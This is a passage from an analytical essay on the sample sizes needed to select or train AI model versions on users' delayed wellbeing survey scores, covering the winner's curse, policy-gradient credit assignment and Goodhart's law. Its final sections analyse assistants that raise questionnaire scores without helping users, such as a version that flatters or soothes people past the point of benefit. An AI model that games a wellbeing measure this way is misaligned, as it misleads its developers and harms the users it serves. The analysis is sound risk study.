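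The trials show similar reductions in the number of people needed. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, about 730 people finished with warm versions and about as many with cold ones. Without adjustment, the interval for emotional health would have extended about 0.10 SD on each side of the estimate instead of 0.05, and narrowing it that much by recruitment alone would have taken about four times as many people. Most of this improvement probably came from adjusting for starting scores, though fitting one curve through all five strengths may also have helped. Zhao and colleagues surveyed loneliness five times and compared each person with their own starting point. This reduced the standard error from about 0.08 to about 0.045, so just over 300 people per group were enough to find an effect of 0.10 SD.

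Testing only the users whom a version is likely to affect can reduce the number needed even further. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab found that emotional use of ChatGPT was concentrated in a small group, and warned that averages across all users might hide its effects. If a version raises wellbeing by 0.4 SD in 5% of users and does nothing for the rest, the overall average rises by 0.02 SD, and detecting that takes 39,250 users per version. Among the affected 5%, about 100 per version would be enough. But the developer would have to identify these users before assigning versions, for example from their past conversations. Identifying them afterwards could bias the comparison, because a version that encourages emotional conversations would change who belongs to the group.

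A longer follow-up requires more users at the start, because people stop answering. If only 37.1% of users answered after a year, as in *Living with AI Companions*, a developer would have to enrol about 17,000 users per version to end up with 6,280.

In the running example, the developer has 10 million completed follow-ups, or 2 million for each of five versions. By the same formula, this is enough to detect a difference of less than 0.003 SD, even without starting scores. With that many users, chance is no longer the main source of error. Suppose one version annoys its unhappiest users so much that some of them skip the survey. If they make up 2% of those who would have answered, and average 1 SD below the mean, the average among the remaining users rises by 0.02 SD, although nobody is better off. Surveying more people doesn't reduce this error. The developer has to keep response rates similar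 across versions, or use starting scores to check who is missing.

### What choosing the best version gains

For a developer choosing among versions, it is more useful to estimate how much better off users will be, on average, with the highest-scoring version than to prove that this version is better. The developer has to release one of them anyway, and if two versions are so similar that the survey can't separate them, choosing the worse one does little harm.

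*Test & Roll* (2018), a study of how large an A/B test should be, looks for the test size that gives the best total result over everyone involved, including the people in the test who receive the worse version. That size is always smaller than the whole population, whereas a conventional significance test can require more users than exist when outcomes are very noisy. The best test size falls when the versions are likely to differ more, because a small test is then enough to find the better one.

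The gain can be calculated from τ (tau), the SD of the versions' real effects on wellbeing, and s, the standard error of each version's average, which is 1/√n. If both the real effects and the errors follow bell curves, the measured scores have an SD of √(τ² + s²).

The best of K measured scores will be ahead of the average by this spread multiplied by m, the expected maximum of K draws from a standard bell curve. The value of m is 0.56 for two versions, 0.85 for three and 1.16 for five. So

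apparent gain = m × √(τ² + s²).

Part of this lead is luck. Real differences account for a fraction τ² ÷ (τ² + s²) of the variation in the measured scores, and on average they account for the same fraction of the winner's lead. Multiplying the apparent gain by this fraction gives

real gain = m × τ² ÷ √(τ² + s²).

This example assumes five versions with a true spread of 0.02 SD, which is reasonable in light of the steering trial. If the trial's 0.04 SD difference in social health between warm and cold versions were real, and each warm version were 0.02 SD above the middle and each cold one 0.02 SD below it, the spread would be 0.02 SD.

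| Users per version | Winner's apparent gain (SD) | Winner's real gain (SD) | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.057 | 0.0095 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 0.035 | 0.016 | 44% |
| 10,000 | 0.026 | 0.021 | 80% |
| 40,000 | 0.024 | 0.023 | 94% |
| 2,000,000 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 99.9% |

With 500 users per version, the version that scores best appears to be 0.057 SD better than the average version but is actually only 0.0095 SD better. With 10,000 users per version, it appears to be 0.026 SD better and is actually 0.021 SD better. Choosing among these five versions with perfect information would gain 0.023 SD. Ten thousand users per version, or 50,000 in total, already provide 89% of that gain. Following up with ten million users, 200 times as many, would add less than 0.003 SD.

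A significance test would overstate how many users the developer needs. Detecting a difference of 0.02 SD between two versions with 80% power takes 39,250 users per version, almost four times the number that captures most of the benefit. Taking users' starting scores into account also increases the gain. If they correlate at 0.73 with final scores, a test with 500 users per version produces a real gain of about 0.013 SD instead of 0.0095 SD.

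A gain of 0.021 SD is tiny for one person. On the eight-item loneliness scale, it is about the same as one user in eight moving one step on one question. Across a large population, it could still matter. If 15% of users are below some cutoff for poor wellbeing, scores follow a bell curve, and the better version raises every score by this amount, about 0.5% of all users would move above the cutoff, or roughly 500,000 in every 100 million.

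The gain depends much more on how much the candidates differ than on how many users are surveyed. If the five versions had a true spread of 0.10 SD, surveying just 500 users per version would give a real gain of 0.106 SD. That is more than four times the gain from 2 million users per version with a spread of 0.02 SD. A developer who wants a larger gain should therefore make the candidates more different before surveying more people. But some users in the test will then receive a version that is noticeably worse for them.

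The differences between versions may also not follow a bell curve. A developer might have four good versions and one bad one, perhaps because a training run produced a version that flatters users. If the bad version leaves people 0.2 SD worse off, a developer choosing at random would release it one time in five, for an average loss of 0.04 SD. A developer who surveyed 500 users per version would almost never pick it. Avoiding one bad version could therefore bring nearly twice the benefit of finding the best of five similar ones, and it takes far fewer users.

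### What more candidates add

Testing more versions increases the gain, but each added version contributes less than the one before. The expected maximum m rises from 1.16 for five versions to 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred, so twenty times as many versions about doubles it. If the number of users is fixed, each added version also leaves fewer users to test the others. The table continues the example with a true spread of 0.02 SD.

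| Versions | Real gain with 10,000 users each (SD) | Real gain with 50,000 users in total (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.020 |

With 50,000 users in total, the gain is highest at around 20 versions. With 100 versions, each has only 500 users, and the gain is slightly lower than with five versions. But the winner's apparent gain would be 0.12 SD, six times its real gain, so a developer who looked only at the winner's score would greatly overestimate the benefit of testing 100 versions.

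The 10 million follow-ups in the running example would be enough to test 100 versions with 100,000 users each, for a real gain of about 0.05 SD. This estimate is probably optimistic because it assumes that the developer can produce 100 versions whose effects vary independently. In practice, many would be close copies of each other and would add little.

Repeating the choice increases the gain faster, but it also increases optimization pressure faster. Twelve monthly choices among five versions, with the same spread each time, would add up to a gain of about 0.25 SD in a year. This assumes that the benefits last, that good changes don't run out, and that the questionnaire remains a valid measure after repeated use.

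### Why the winner's score is too high

The difference between the apparent and real gains is the winner's curse, which occurs even if the survey treats every version fairly. Smith and Winkler (2006) proved in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when someone chooses the option with the highest estimate, its true value will on average be lower than that estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased. This is because an option is more likely to come first if its estimate happened to be too high.

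If three options are equally good, the estimate for the top scorer will be too high by 0.85 standard errors on average. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on this effect, quotes a textbook figure of about two standard errors for 30 equally good options. In a trial with 400 users per version, the standard error is 0.05 SD, so the top scorer among three identical versions would seem to improve wellbeing by about 0.04 SD, and the top scorer among 30 by about 0.10 SD.

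The overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler reported in 2006. Their 2007 correction fixed an error in the original simulation. When the true values of three options are one standard error apart, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.54 standard errors, not 0.22 as first reported, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are two standard errors apart, the overestimate falls to 0.21 and the decision maker picks the best option 92% of the time. With 400 users per version, two standard errors is 0.10 SD, so the true averages would have to be that far apart before the developer could be fairly confident of choosing the best of three.

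*Valuing Winners* (2026) separates the winner's curse, which is how much the chosen option's score overstates its true value, from regret, which is how much worse that option is than the best one available. Regret depends on which option the developer chose, not on its estimated score, so an inflated score does not itself make the choice worse. In the example with five versions and 500 users each, the winner's score exceeds its own true value by an average of 0.047 SD and the best version's true value by an average of 0.034 SD. The average regret is 0.014 SD.

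The overestimate matters when the developer uses the score for more than picking the best version. A version that costs more to run might be worth releasing for a gain of 0.057 SD but not for 0.0095 SD. The developer might also publish the figure, or add up the winners' scores over a year and conclude that its users are much better off than they are.

One remedy is shrinkage, which reduces each score according to how much of the variation is likely to be noise. Smith and Winkler recommend doing this with Bayes' rule, which combines each measurement with an expectation formed beforehand. In the example, the developer multiplies each version's lead over the average by τ² ÷ (τ² + s²). With 500 users per version, this factor is one sixth, which reduces an apparent lead of 0.057 SD to 0.0095 SD. With 10,000 users per version, it is four fifths, which reduces a lead of 0.026 SD to 0.021 SD.

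Shrinkage can change the order of the versions, including which comes first, but only if they have different numbers of users. Suppose a version with 500 users scores 0.05 SD above average and one with 10,000 users scores 0.02 SD above. After shrinkage, their expected advantages are 0.008 SD and 0.016 SD, so the developer should release the second.

However, shrinkage requires a value for the true spread. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the adjusted estimates still depend on earlier guesses, which might contain unnoticed mistakes. The objection has some merit, since a developer who assumed a spread of 0.05 instead of 0.02 would shrink the 0.057 only to 0.032, more than three times the real gain. Testing five versions with 500 users each can't establish the true spread, because five sixths of the variation among their scores is noise.

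Past experiments are a better guide to what to expect. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), a paper on A/B tests at technology companies, describes a method that bases expectations on data and varies the amount of shrinkage by experiment, so that a wrong general expectation does less damage. A developer would first have to build up a record of experiments on delayed wellbeing outcomes, at perhaps one test a month.

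The other remedy is a fresh trial. The limit on selection bias from *How much does your data exploration overfit*, by Daniel Russo and James Zou, shows why this works. The average overestimate is at most

s × √(2 × I),

where I is the information, in nats, that the choice reveals about the chance errors in the scores. If the developer picks the best of K equally good versions, I is ln K. For five versions with 500 users each, the limit is 0.080 SD, and the actual overestimate is 0.052. If the versions really differ, the choice depends less on luck, so I is smaller. And if the developer measures the winner again with new users, the earlier choice reveals nothing about the new errors. I is then zero, and so is the bias.

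The new trial may need more users than the 50,000 it took to choose among the five versions. Confirming a gain of 0.02 SD over the current version with 80% power takes 39,250 users per version, or 78,500 in total, though adjusting for users' starting scores could reduce the total to about 37,000. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* calls large replications prohibitively expensive. That is less true of a short questionnaire at a company with hundreds of millions of users, but the developer would have to wait another month for the results.

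To avoid waiting, the developer could choose the winner using half of the original users, 5,000 per version, and estimate its advantage using the other half. The real gain would fall slightly, from 0.021 to 0.019 SD. The estimate would be unbiased, but its standard error would be about 0.016 SD, almost as large as the gain. Applying shrinkage to the data from all 10,000 users per version would give a typical error of about 0.009 SD, provided the assumed spread was right.

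Because a fresh trial takes place later, it can show whether a version's effect on wellbeing has faded, which shrinkage and a split sample cannot. Effects on engagement did fade in the steering trial, where the warm versions lost more than half of their initial lead within a month.

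## What would it take to train individual responses on the outcome?

To train on later wellbeing, a developer has to learn which kinds of response helped, not just which version did better. The number of users needed depends mainly on how many aspects of the assistant's behaviour vary at once and whether each user gets the same behaviour all month. In an idealized calculation, it ranges from a few thousand to more than a hundred million.

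### The policy-gradient estimator

A policy gradient is an estimate of how to adjust a model's weights so that its average reward rises. If a developer has outcomes for N users who each received 300 responses, the basic estimator is

gradient = (1/N) × Σ (R − b) × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₃₀₀),

where Σ means adding up over all users. R is one user's outcome, and b is a baseline, which here is the average outcome. Each s is a push: the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that response more likely at that point in the conversation. In symbols, it is ∇ log π(response | conversation so far), where π is the probability that the model gives to the response. Training moves the weights a short way along the gradient.

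Each user has only one outcome, so the formula multiplies all 300 pushes by the same number and gives every response the same credit. The estimate is still right on average, because the pushes from responses that made no difference cancel out over enough users.

With a limited number of users, the pushes cancel only partly. Each one points in a more or less random direction, and its size depends on how good or bad the user's month was, mostly for reasons unrelated to the assistant. The variances of independent pushes add, so the noise from 300 responses has 300 times the variance of the noise from one, or about 17 times the standard deviation.

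*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) gives the general form of this argument. If the outcome is only weakly related to any single action, the variance of a policy gradient grows almost in proportion to the number of actions. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) reports a test of a similar prediction on a toy task. A model labelled handwritten digits and got a reward for each correct label, but the training algorithm also credited that reward to earlier, unrelated labels. As the span of credited actions increased from 1 to 256, the data needed to reach 99% accuracy rose roughly linearly. The fit was worse for short spans and large models, and each digit was independent of the last, unlike messages in a conversation.

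*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment in language models, cautions that no universal multiplier links the length of an interaction to the noise, because the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the model's choices are related to each other. The factor of 300 is therefore a reference point, and the factor for a real assistant could be lower or higher.

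### How many users an idealized case needs

Suppose the assistant's behaviour varies in D independent directions, such as how often it disagrees, how long its replies are and how often it suggests calling a friend. D is the effective dimension of the problem. We measure each direction in SDs of the assistant's variation. Assume the outcome is linear in behaviour, so that some combination of the directions raises it most per SD. As in the running example, a shift of one SD in that best direction, kept up for the whole month, raises the outcome by 0.05 SD. Each of the 300 responses contributes equally to that increase.

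A common measure of an estimated gradient's accuracy is the squared cosine of the angle between it and the true gradient. It is 1 when the estimate points exactly the right way and 0 when the estimate is useless. If the behaviour follows a bell curve in every direction, the squared cosine is also the share of the model's movement, measured by KL divergence, that goes in the useful direction, and the rest is drift. A squared cosine of one half means the angle is 45 degrees, and a step then achieves 71% of what a perfectly aimed step of the same length would.

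In the easier case, the assistant behaves consistently. The developer draws a random combination of behaviours for each user and keeps it for the month, so each user provides one noisy reading in each of the D directions. The true gradient has a squared length of 0.05², or 0.0025. The noise has a variance of about 1/N in each direction, or D/N in total, which gives

squared cosine ≈ 0.0025 ÷ (0.0025 + D/N).

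This equals one half when D/N is 0.0025, so the developer needs 400 × D users.

In the harder case, every response varies independently. The true gradient is no larger than before, because each of the 300 responses has only 1/300 of the effect. But the noise is now 300 × D/N, so the developer needs 300 times as many users, or 120,000 × D.

| | Each user's assistant is consistent | Every response varies independently |
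|---|---|---|
| Users needed for D = 10 | 4,000 | 1.2 million |
| Users needed for D = 1,000 | 400,000 | 120 million |
| Squared cosine with 10 million users, D = 10 | above 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Squared cosine with 10 million users, D = 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.08 |

The 10 million follow-ups in the running example would support about 25,000 directions if each user's assistant were consistent, but only 83 if every response varied independently. With 1,000 directions and independent responses, a step would achieve 28% of the possible improvement, and 92% of the model's movement would be drift. That drift would not affect wellbeing in this example, but it could make the assistant less accurate or less safe.

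With enough data, training can gain more than selection from the same amount of change. Five versions that vary at random along ten such directions would have a true spread of 0.05 SD, and picking the best of them with perfect information would gain 0.058 SD. Each version would be about 3.2 SD from the average version, mostly in directions that make no difference to users. A training step of the same length, with a squared cosine of one half, would gain about 0.11 SD. The advantage grows with D, at least until the steps are too long for the straight-line assumption to be believable.

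Nobody has measured D for wellbeing. Ten directions might be ten broad traits, such as warmth or bluntness. If the effect of each trait depended on the topic and the kind of user, with ten of each, there would be 1,000 directions.

The number of weights is a poor guide to how many users the training would need. Thinking Machines found that reinforcement learning on mathematics worked just as well when it adjusted only about 3 million added parameters as when it adjusted all 8 billion of the model's weights. If all 3 million were independent directions, even the consistent case would take 1.2 billion users, as many as use ChatGPT in a week. But Salimans and colleagues point out that a model can have far more parameters than its problem has dimensions. For example, copying every input of a regression and giving each copy its own parameter doubles the number of parameters without making the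 problem harder.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that a well-pretrained model has only a short way to move, which is a reason to expect a small D. Pretraining data includes a great deal about how to comfort and advise people, so this could well be true of wellbeing too. But the paper's evidence comes from tasks with much cleaner rewards.

### Why training does not have to detect each response's effect

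The effect of one response is too small to test separately in practice, but that doesn't necessarily make training on later outcomes hopeless. If 300 responses share an effect of 0.05 SD equally, each contributes about 0.00017 SD. By the formula for comparing two versions, detecting a difference of that size with 80% power would take about 565 million users per arm for each of the 300 responses.

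This calculation is about whether a single response helped, such as the 40th response to a particular user. For training, the developer only needs to know whether responses of that kind tend to help. Every user provides up to 300 examples, and a gradient pools all of them.

In the idealized case with a single direction, 120,000 users are enough, about 4,700 times fewer than 565 million. Pooling the responses reduces the number by a factor of 300. The remaining factor of about 16 comes from accepting weaker evidence, because a training step only has to move the model in roughly the right direction, whereas a significance test has to limit the risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist.

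However, pooling works only if the responses have something in common. If a reply helps because of a detail that never recurs, data from more users won't show that the detail helped.

### What breaks the assumptions

Effects are unlikely to be equal across responses, since most messages have little to do with how a person feels. Suppose 10 of a user's 300 responses carry the whole effect. This makes no difference to a developer who credits all 300, because the total effect and the noise stay the same. But a developer who could tell in advance which responses matter could leave out the rest. If the developer credits m responses that carry a fraction f of the effect,

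users needed = 400 × D × m ÷ f².

Crediting the right 10 responses would reduce the number of users required from 120,000 × D to 4,000 × D. For 1,000 directions, that is 4 million users, which the running example could supply. Even if those 10 responses accounted for only half of the effect, the number required would be 16,000 × D.

It is hard to identify which responses affected a user's later wellbeing, because a reply about a work schedule might matter more to someone's month than a conversation about feelings. Zhang describes a method, CARL, that assigns credit only at the points where a model is most uncertain about its next action. On the tasks its developers tested, CARL matched ordinary training with 72% fewer updates. An assistant's uncertainty between two phrasings is probably a weaker guide to which responses affect a person's life.

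The same formula shows when crediting only recent responses helps. Reinforcement learning often does this through discounting, which gives an action less credit the longer it came before the reward. If all responses matter equally and the developer credits only the last 75, then f is one quarter and the requirement rises to 480,000 × D, four times as many users. If the last 75 carry the whole effect, the requirement falls to 30,000 × D. Salimans and colleagues warn that discounting biases the estimate when actions have long-lasting effects, the kind a delayed wellbeing outcome is supposed to capture.

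Feedback that arrives immediately avoids the problem. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on what users wrote next. In 26.5% of the user messages in a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, users tried a request again and added some feedback, such as asking for more detail. The researchers had the model rewrite its earlier response using this feedback and trained it to prefer the rewrite. Since the feedback directly follows the response, m is 1. But a request for more detail only shows what the user wanted at that moment, and doesn't measure how they were doing a month later.

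The combined effect of many responses may also differ from the sum of their individual effects. In the example from Anderson and colleagues, one reassuring reply does no harm, but weeks of reassurance keep a user from facing a problem. If the assistant chooses between reassurance and a harder question by a coin toss each time, only about one user in a million will get reassurance 20 times in a row. A developer who varies each response independently would therefore almost never see the effect of constant reassurance. Giving each user an assistant that consistently does one or the other would let the developer measure that effect directly, as an ordinary comparison of versions does.

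Users' outcomes are not fully independent either. If a company gives the assistant to 1,000 employees and then announces layoffs, their outcomes will fall together and provide far less information than 1,000 independent measurements. Subtracting an average corrects for events that affect everybody, but not for those that affect one workplace or family.

Finally, the best direction in which to adjust the model changes as the model does, and each batch of outcomes takes a month to arrive. The developer can reuse old outcomes through importance weighting, which gives more weight to months that the new version would have been more likely than the old one to produce. This quickly becomes unreliable when a month contains 300 separate choices. If every response has shifted by 0.1 SD, the weights become so uneven that 10 million old follow-ups are only as informative as about 500,000 new ones. After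 a shift of 0.2 SD, they are only as informative as about 60. With one consistent choice per user, they would still be as informative as almost 4 million new ones after a shift of a full SD.

Skipping the correction is risky too. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* observes that reinforcement learning on language models is unusually sensitive to stale data. Tiny numerical differences between the model that wrote the responses and the model in training can make a run collapse. A month-old log comes from a model that has since changed much more.

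### Why a user's month cannot be rerun

Developers who train models on mathematics or programming can reduce noise by comparing several attempts at the same problem, but this method is unavailable when the reward is a user's later wellbeing. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt gets its own reward minus the group's average. If 4 out of 16 attempts are right, each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The problem is equally hard for all 16 attempts, so its difficulty cancels out, leaving only the differences between the attempts.

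To do the same for wellbeing, a developer would have to give one person 16 different replies, each from the same starting point, and compare how the following month went after each. The assistant can easily write 16 replies, but the user receives only one, so the developer can observe only that reply's outcome. The developer could instead compare the user with 15 similar people, but that comparison would still include all the differences between their lives, which GRPO would have removed.

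GRPO is crude even where it works, because it gives every part of an attempt the same credit, as the basic estimator does. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds that GRPO compares each action with the average reward from the start of the task, although the chances of success may have changed a great deal by the time the model acts. Newer methods assign credit more precisely, but many also depend on repeated attempts. *Self-Credit* (2026) has a model note which of its own steps were critical, then compares those steps between successful and failed attempts at the same prompt. Another approach restarts the model partway through a solution and counts how often it succeeds from there.

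According to Zhang, measuring the effect of an action requires a researcher to restore the exact situation before it, try the action and an alternative, and let both run on under the same rules. A developer can do this with a sandboxed computer but not with a person. The developer could replay the conversation with a simulated user, but the result would show what the simulator predicts, not what would have happened to the real user.

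If the situation can't be restored, the record of a conversation may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or harmed. Zhang proves this with an example in which a hidden condition determines both which action the agent takes and how well that action works. Two worlds can then produce identical records even though the action helps in one and harms in the other.

The policy gradient avoids this problem because a user's unspoken mood cannot influence the random draw that determines the assistant's wording. This protection holds only if the developer logs everything the assistant saw, including its memory of earlier conversations, and if both wordings had a real chance of appearing. Methods that replace the real outcome with a model's judgement of which responses deserved credit may lose this protection, which is one reason to be careful with them.

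Most research on credit assignment has addressed easier problems. Zhang finds that researchers have generally tested it on interactions of 5 to 30 turns, usually with a clear success or failure at the end. The survey describes assigning credit for uncertain, subjective or long-delayed outcomes as largely unsolved.

### Baselines and potential-based shaping

The safest remedy is a better baseline. Instead of subtracting the average outcome of all users, the developer can subtract the outcome that a questionnaire at the start of the month predicts for each user. With the correlation of 0.73 that Russell found for loneliness scores, this removes just over half of the variance and cuts the requirement from 120,000 × D to about 56,000 × D. As long as the baseline does not depend on the response being evaluated, a bad baseline wastes data but does not bias training.

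The baseline can also change during the month. If a user mentions in the third week that a parent has died, the expected outcome drops, so the death counts against only the earlier responses, whose baseline was set before the news. If such events were spread evenly over the month and the assistant learned of each one immediately, updating the baseline would remove half of the remaining variance on average. The requirement would then be about 28,000 × D users, which is still 28 million for 1,000 directions.

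Potential-based shaping, in which Anderson and colleagues would reward each change in a forecast of the user's outcome, amounts to the same thing in this estimator. If the developer sets the forecast to zero once the real outcome is in, all the rewards that follow a given response add up to

final outcome − forecast just before that response.

Because this is an updated baseline, shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged even when the forecast is poor, but it cannot remove the luck that comes after a response.

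Both methods need a good forecast, which is hard to learn from one outcome per user. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ESOpt*, note that a critic, the model that makes such forecasts during training, needs a warm-up period before its values are meaningful, and that rewards which come only at the end make its early estimates unreliable. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) finds that critics trained on sparse outcomes struggle to compare actions reliably. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that critics have generally done worse than GRPO-style training for language models. With GRPO ruled out, a developer who trains on wellbeing has to use critics, which others have mostly abandoned.

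### Dividing the credit between responses

Other methods estimate how much each response contributed. Zhang describes RUDDER, a method from 2019 that trains a model to predict the final outcome from a partial record. The credit for each step is the change in the prediction when that step is added. If the predicted outcome is 0.02 SD above average before a response and 0.05 SD above average after it, the response gets a credit of 0.03 SD, regardless of what happens to the user later.

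RUDDER can therefore remove future luck, which a baseline cannot, but the developer has to trust the predictor. If the predictor has learned that people who receive cheerful replies tend to have good months, it will credit cheerfulness, even if the assistant is only cheerful with people who were already happy. A predictor can also be accurate overall without providing useful information about the assistant's effect. In the running example, the assistant accounts for about 0.25% of the variance in outcomes, so a predictor that didn't use its responses at all could still forecast almost as well as the best possible one.

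Hindsight credit assignment, also from 2019, starts from the outcome and looks back. For each action, it compares the probability that the agent would take it with the probability that the agent took it given how things turned out:

ratio = probability of the action given the outcome ÷ original probability of the action.

A ratio above 1 means that the action was more common before this outcome than usual, so it gets extra credit.

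Tan and colleagues adapted the idea to language models. Their system adds the successful outcome to the model's prompt, then measures the probability the model now assigns to each action it took. On simulated online shopping, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 66.1% under GRPO to 73.8%. On simulated household tasks, the rate rose from 77.6% to 91.4%.

These tasks suit the method because many of an agent's steps can be inferred from its success. For example, an agent that delivered a clean mug to the right shelf must have picked up a mug. But a user's good month is almost no evidence of what the assistant did in any one reply. Suppose the assistant challenges users in half of the replies where it could, and each challenge raises the outcome by 0.00017 SD relative to the average reply. Among users who finish the month above average, challenges will make up 50.007% of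 those replies, a ratio of 1.00013.

A language model could not judge such a ratio just from being told that a user ended the month happy. It would probably credit the replies that sound as if they would make someone happy. Zhang makes a similar point about hindsight methods in general: knowing the outcome is not enough to separate an action's contribution from luck. Here nearly all of the outcome is luck, so training on the credit would mostly mean training on the model's existing beliefs about good advice, which may be sensible, rather than on users' outcomes.

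Labelling the individual steps has the same difficulty. *TRACE* (2026) says step-by-step supervision often requires a trained critic, labels from people or models, repeated continuations from the middle of a task, or features designed for the particular task. A person can check whether each line of a mathematical proof follows from the previous ones, but to label the replies in a conversation about a divorce, they would first have to know which replies help people in the long run, which is what the developer wanted to learn from the outcomes.

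### Keeping each user's assistant consistent

The largest saving in the table came from keeping the assistant's behaviour fixed for each user. Evolution strategies train models in this way. The developer adds a random change to the weights, rather than varying individual actions, then runs the altered model for a whole episode and records the reward. After many runs, the developer averages the changes, weighting each by its run's reward, and moves the model in the direction of that average.

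For wellbeing, an episode would be one user's month with the assistant. Each user would get a slightly different version of the assistant, and the outcome would count as evidence about that one change instead of about 300 separate choices. Salimans and colleagues recommend the approach when episodes are long, actions have lasting effects, and there is no good forecast of the outcome. Wellbeing fits this description closely.

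The drawback is that the method has to search among possible changes to the weights. Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, derived limits on how much data each approach needs. The limit for random changes to the weights grows with the number of weights and does not depend on the length of the task, while the limit for random actions grows with the length of the task and the number of dimensions in each action. Tasks may have to be longer than the theory predicts before varying the weights becomes the better choice. In one experiment in *Exploration in Action Space* (2020), the predicted length was 100 steps, but the difference showed up only at 160.

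Zheng and colleagues tested evolution strategies on a language model with 4 billion parameters, using Sudoku puzzles that took at least 5, 10 or 15 moves and gave a reward only at the end. The method was competitive with reinforcement learning on the shorter puzzles and ahead by 12.5 percentage points on the longest, which agrees with the theory. But the test used only 32 puzzles of each length, so the lead amounts to about four puzzles, and 15 moves are far fewer than 300 responses.

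Giving many users different weights is technically feasible. According to Thinking Machines, one server can hold many small sets of added parameters in memory and use them at once. To keep D small, the developer could vary only a few chosen traits, such as warmth, which was varied in the steering trial.

The changes have to be large, which is a difficulty. An assistant's sampled responses vary anyway, but a developer has to create consistent differences between users' assistants on purpose, and some people will spend a month with an assistant that is worse for them. A cautious developer might vary each trait by only 0.1 SD instead of a full SD. The effect on users would then be a tenth as large, and the requirement would rise a hundredfold, from 400 × D to 40,000 × D. That is only three times better than letting every response vary independently.

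## How does Goodhart's law show itself under selection and under training?

Even a developer with enough users to act on a wellbeing outcome would be relying on questionnaire answers, which can rise when wellbeing does not. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from its goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Each can affect both selection and training, though to different degrees.

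### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Regressional Goodhart occurs because a measure equals the goal plus some error, so picking high scores also picks large errors. In the winner's curse, the error is luck. Surveying more people reduces that error, but not errors built into the questionnaire. For example, the WHO-5 asks whether people woke up feeling rested, so an assistant version that happens to talk a lot about bedtimes could score well even if its users' lives are no better overall.

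Suppose that the versions' real effects have a spread of 0.02 SD, as before, and that their effects on the questionnaire alone have a spread of 0.01 SD. The real share of the winner's lead is then

0.02² ÷ (0.02² + 0.01²) = 80%.

Even with unlimited users, a developer choosing the best of five versions would see a lead of 0.026 SD, of which 0.021 SD would be real.

Training on the same questionnaire would reinforce talk about bedtimes along with more helpful habits. If the effects add up in the same proportions, 80% of the gain is again real, but the total gain can be much larger. If training raised scores by 0.26 SD, about 0.05 SD of that would exist only on the questionnaire, ten times as much as from a single choice among five versions. Users would still be better off by 0.21 SD, so this kind of error makes the improvement look larger than it is but doesn't make users worse off.

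That reassurance depends on how the errors are distributed. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), errors that follow a bell curve produce only a weak form of Goodhart's law. If very large errors are more common than very large real benefits, higher scores among the top candidates can go with lower true values. For example, one possible version in 1,000 might use a trick that raises people's answers by 0.3 SD without helping them. A choice among five versions would include such a version about one time in 200, while a search through 5,000 would almost certainly find one and rank it first.

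Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization moves the assistant into a range where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low above the speed it was built for. The WHO-5 includes a question about feeling calm, and an assistant that talks users out of needless worry probably does them good. But users could also stay calm by ignoring their debts or a lump that a doctor should see.

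Let x be how much more soothing the assistant has become, in SDs of its ordinary variation. Suppose that the questionnaire score rises by 0.05x while real wellbeing changes by 0.05x − 0.01x². The best-scoring of five random versions would be about 1.16 SD more soothing than average, which would raise the score by 0.058 SD and real wellbeing by about 0.045 SD. If training made the assistant 5 SD more soothing, the score would rise by 0.25 SD and wellbeing would not change. At 7 SD, the score would be up 0.35 SD and wellbeing down 0.14 SD. The real gain rises and then falls, like the curves that Gao and colleagues measured.

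Selection can reach the harmful range only if someone includes a candidate version that falls within it. An engineer might write a system prompt telling the assistant never to raise an unpleasant subject, and that version could win the survey. Training can reach the harmful range without anyone intending it, because each small step raises the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest form to deal with, since Bayes' rule can correct for it, as shrinkage does for the winner's curse. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate. Data from ordinary versions would barely reveal the x² term in this example, because the term is small near the starting point.

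### Causal and adversarial Goodhart

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure in a way that bypasses its link to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example is a teacher who raises pupils' test scores by changing the marks. Gao and colleagues give an example closer to assistants. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favour length. Optimizing for that model's score then produces longer answers that are no better.

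In version selection, random assignment can show that a version raised its users' scores, but not how it did so. For example, people might use that version mostly at weekends, so more of them answer the questionnaire on a Saturday, when they feel better than on a Monday.

In training, the risk is greatest when the reward is based on a model's prediction of the outcome rather than the real outcome. For example, the reward model could learn that people who are planning a holiday tend to have good months, and reward the assistant for bringing up holidays, even with users who can't afford one. Training on real outcomes mostly avoids this mistake, but it requires waiting a month for each update, which makes it tempting to use predictions instead.

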